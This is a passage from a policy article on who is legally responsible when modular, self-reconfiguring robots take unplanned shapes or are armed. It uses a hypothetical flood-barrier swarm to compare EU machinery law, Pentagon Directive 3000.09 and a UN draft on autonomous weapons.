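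Responsibility is difficult to assign when a machine takes a dangerous shape that nobody planned. The change may look like a substantial modification, but no person or company carried it out, and a robot cannot take on legal duties. It is most reasonable to hold the original manufacturer responsible, since it sold a machine that could leave the range of shapes it had assessed. If the owner had switched off the limits on that range, the owner should be responsible instead. Regulators could clarify this in guidance before an accident happens.

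The EU's 2023 machinery regulation treats a company that makes a machine for its own use as a manufacturer. If a firm bought one of Columbia University's modular robots and had it assemble a second, the firm might be the manufacturer of the copy. It would then have to show that the copy was safe, even though every module came from the original robot's supplier.

### A flood barrier that acquires weapons

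Suppose a European city buys 20 robots that drive to a riverbank, lock together and raise panels against a flood. They rearrange themselves when the water rises. The US Army later acquires the robots to protect a base in Europe and adds guns to them. The table covers five stages of this example.

| Stage | EU Machinery Regulation | Directive 3000.09 | December 2025 draft from the UN talks |
|---|---|---|---|
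| The city uses the unarmed robots | Applies, and the manufacturer assesses the planned shapes | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The city adds longer arms that the manufacturer did not plan | The city may become the manufacturer | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The Army adds guns, and an operator selects each target | Excludes the guns, but may leave doubt about the converted robots | Requires testing and legal review, but no senior review | Probably does not apply |
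| New software lets the group select targets | Same as above | Requires senior approval, unless an exception applies | Would apply, but binds nobody |
| The armed group takes a new shape | Same as above | May require tests, but shape alone does not trigger a senior review | Leaves the question open |

The EU column is in doubt because the 2023 text excludes both weapons and machinery specially designed and built for military or police use, and a civilian flood robot was not specially designed for either use. The Army's safest course would be to keep the civilian safety assessment for moving and docking and add a military review for the guns.

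The software update that lets the robots select targets turns an existing non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, so the Army would normally need the three officials' approval before formal development and again before use. Adding guns does not by itself make the group autonomous in the directive's sense, even if the robots drive and join together with no one directing them.

The group falls under the exception for defending deployed autonomous vehicles if its guns fire only at drones attacking the robots, and an operator supervises and can stop them. This could make the update much easier, though the group would still need testing and a legal review. The exception would no longer apply if the Army later extended the targets to people on foot, so a small edit to the target list can matter more legally than rebuilding the whole barrier.

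Suppose the armed group then splits in two to close a second gap. One half takes the guns, the other takes the best cameras, and they share images by radio. The Army could argue that its approval still holds because the algorithms, mission and targets are the same. A careful reviewer should disagree if the original tests covered only cameras mounted beside the guns. The testing rules give the Pentagon grounds to ask for more tests, but somebody would first have to notice the split.

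Even unarmed, the robots could also do serious harm if an army used them to close a road to fleeing civilians. Directive 3000.09 would not apply, because they carry no weapon. The Machinery Regulation might require the panels to stop before crushing someone, but it does not govern the decision to close the road. The law of war would still bind the commander who gave the order.

### Whether existing law is enough

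The first argument for relying on existing law is that whoever sells a machine, owns it or orders it into action keeps their legal duties when it changes shape. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told Alabama Public Radio that the commander remains accountable for the lawful use of force because a machine cannot be held accountable. The Red Cross also wants a new treaty, but her point applies under the present rules.

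Existing policy can also change faster than a treaty. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that Directive 3000.09 needs tighter definitions rather than a rewrite. Detailed rules for self-assembling weapons would be premature because lawmakers would have to base them on small prototypes and might regulate the wrong features.

The main argument for new rules is that the present checks are weak. States review their own weapons and can keep the reviews secret. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its directive, although it must tell Congress about changes (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The June 2026 memorandum requires that no company or adversary be able to materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, but it has no similar rule for systems that modify themselves.

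In a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, three of ten officials working on military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor those projects after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). This is worrying for machines that can change form after testing, even though ten is a small sample out of more than 300 projects, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI rather than Directive 3000.09.

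On balance, existing law is adequate for deciding who is responsible, but it doesn't reliably identify when a machine's change to itself makes its approval out of date. The Pentagon could correct this in its pending update by adding physical configuration to the five triggers and requiring weapons to stop working outside their approved range. EU regulators could do much the same for civilian machines through guidance on who remains the manufacturer.

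Neither measure would bind other governments, which is the stronger reason for a treaty. A treaty could be useful without mentioning modules or docking. The human check on targets that diplomats removed from the Geneva draft would have applied to weapons of any shape. It would also have discouraged armies from building groups of armed machines too large for people to supervise.
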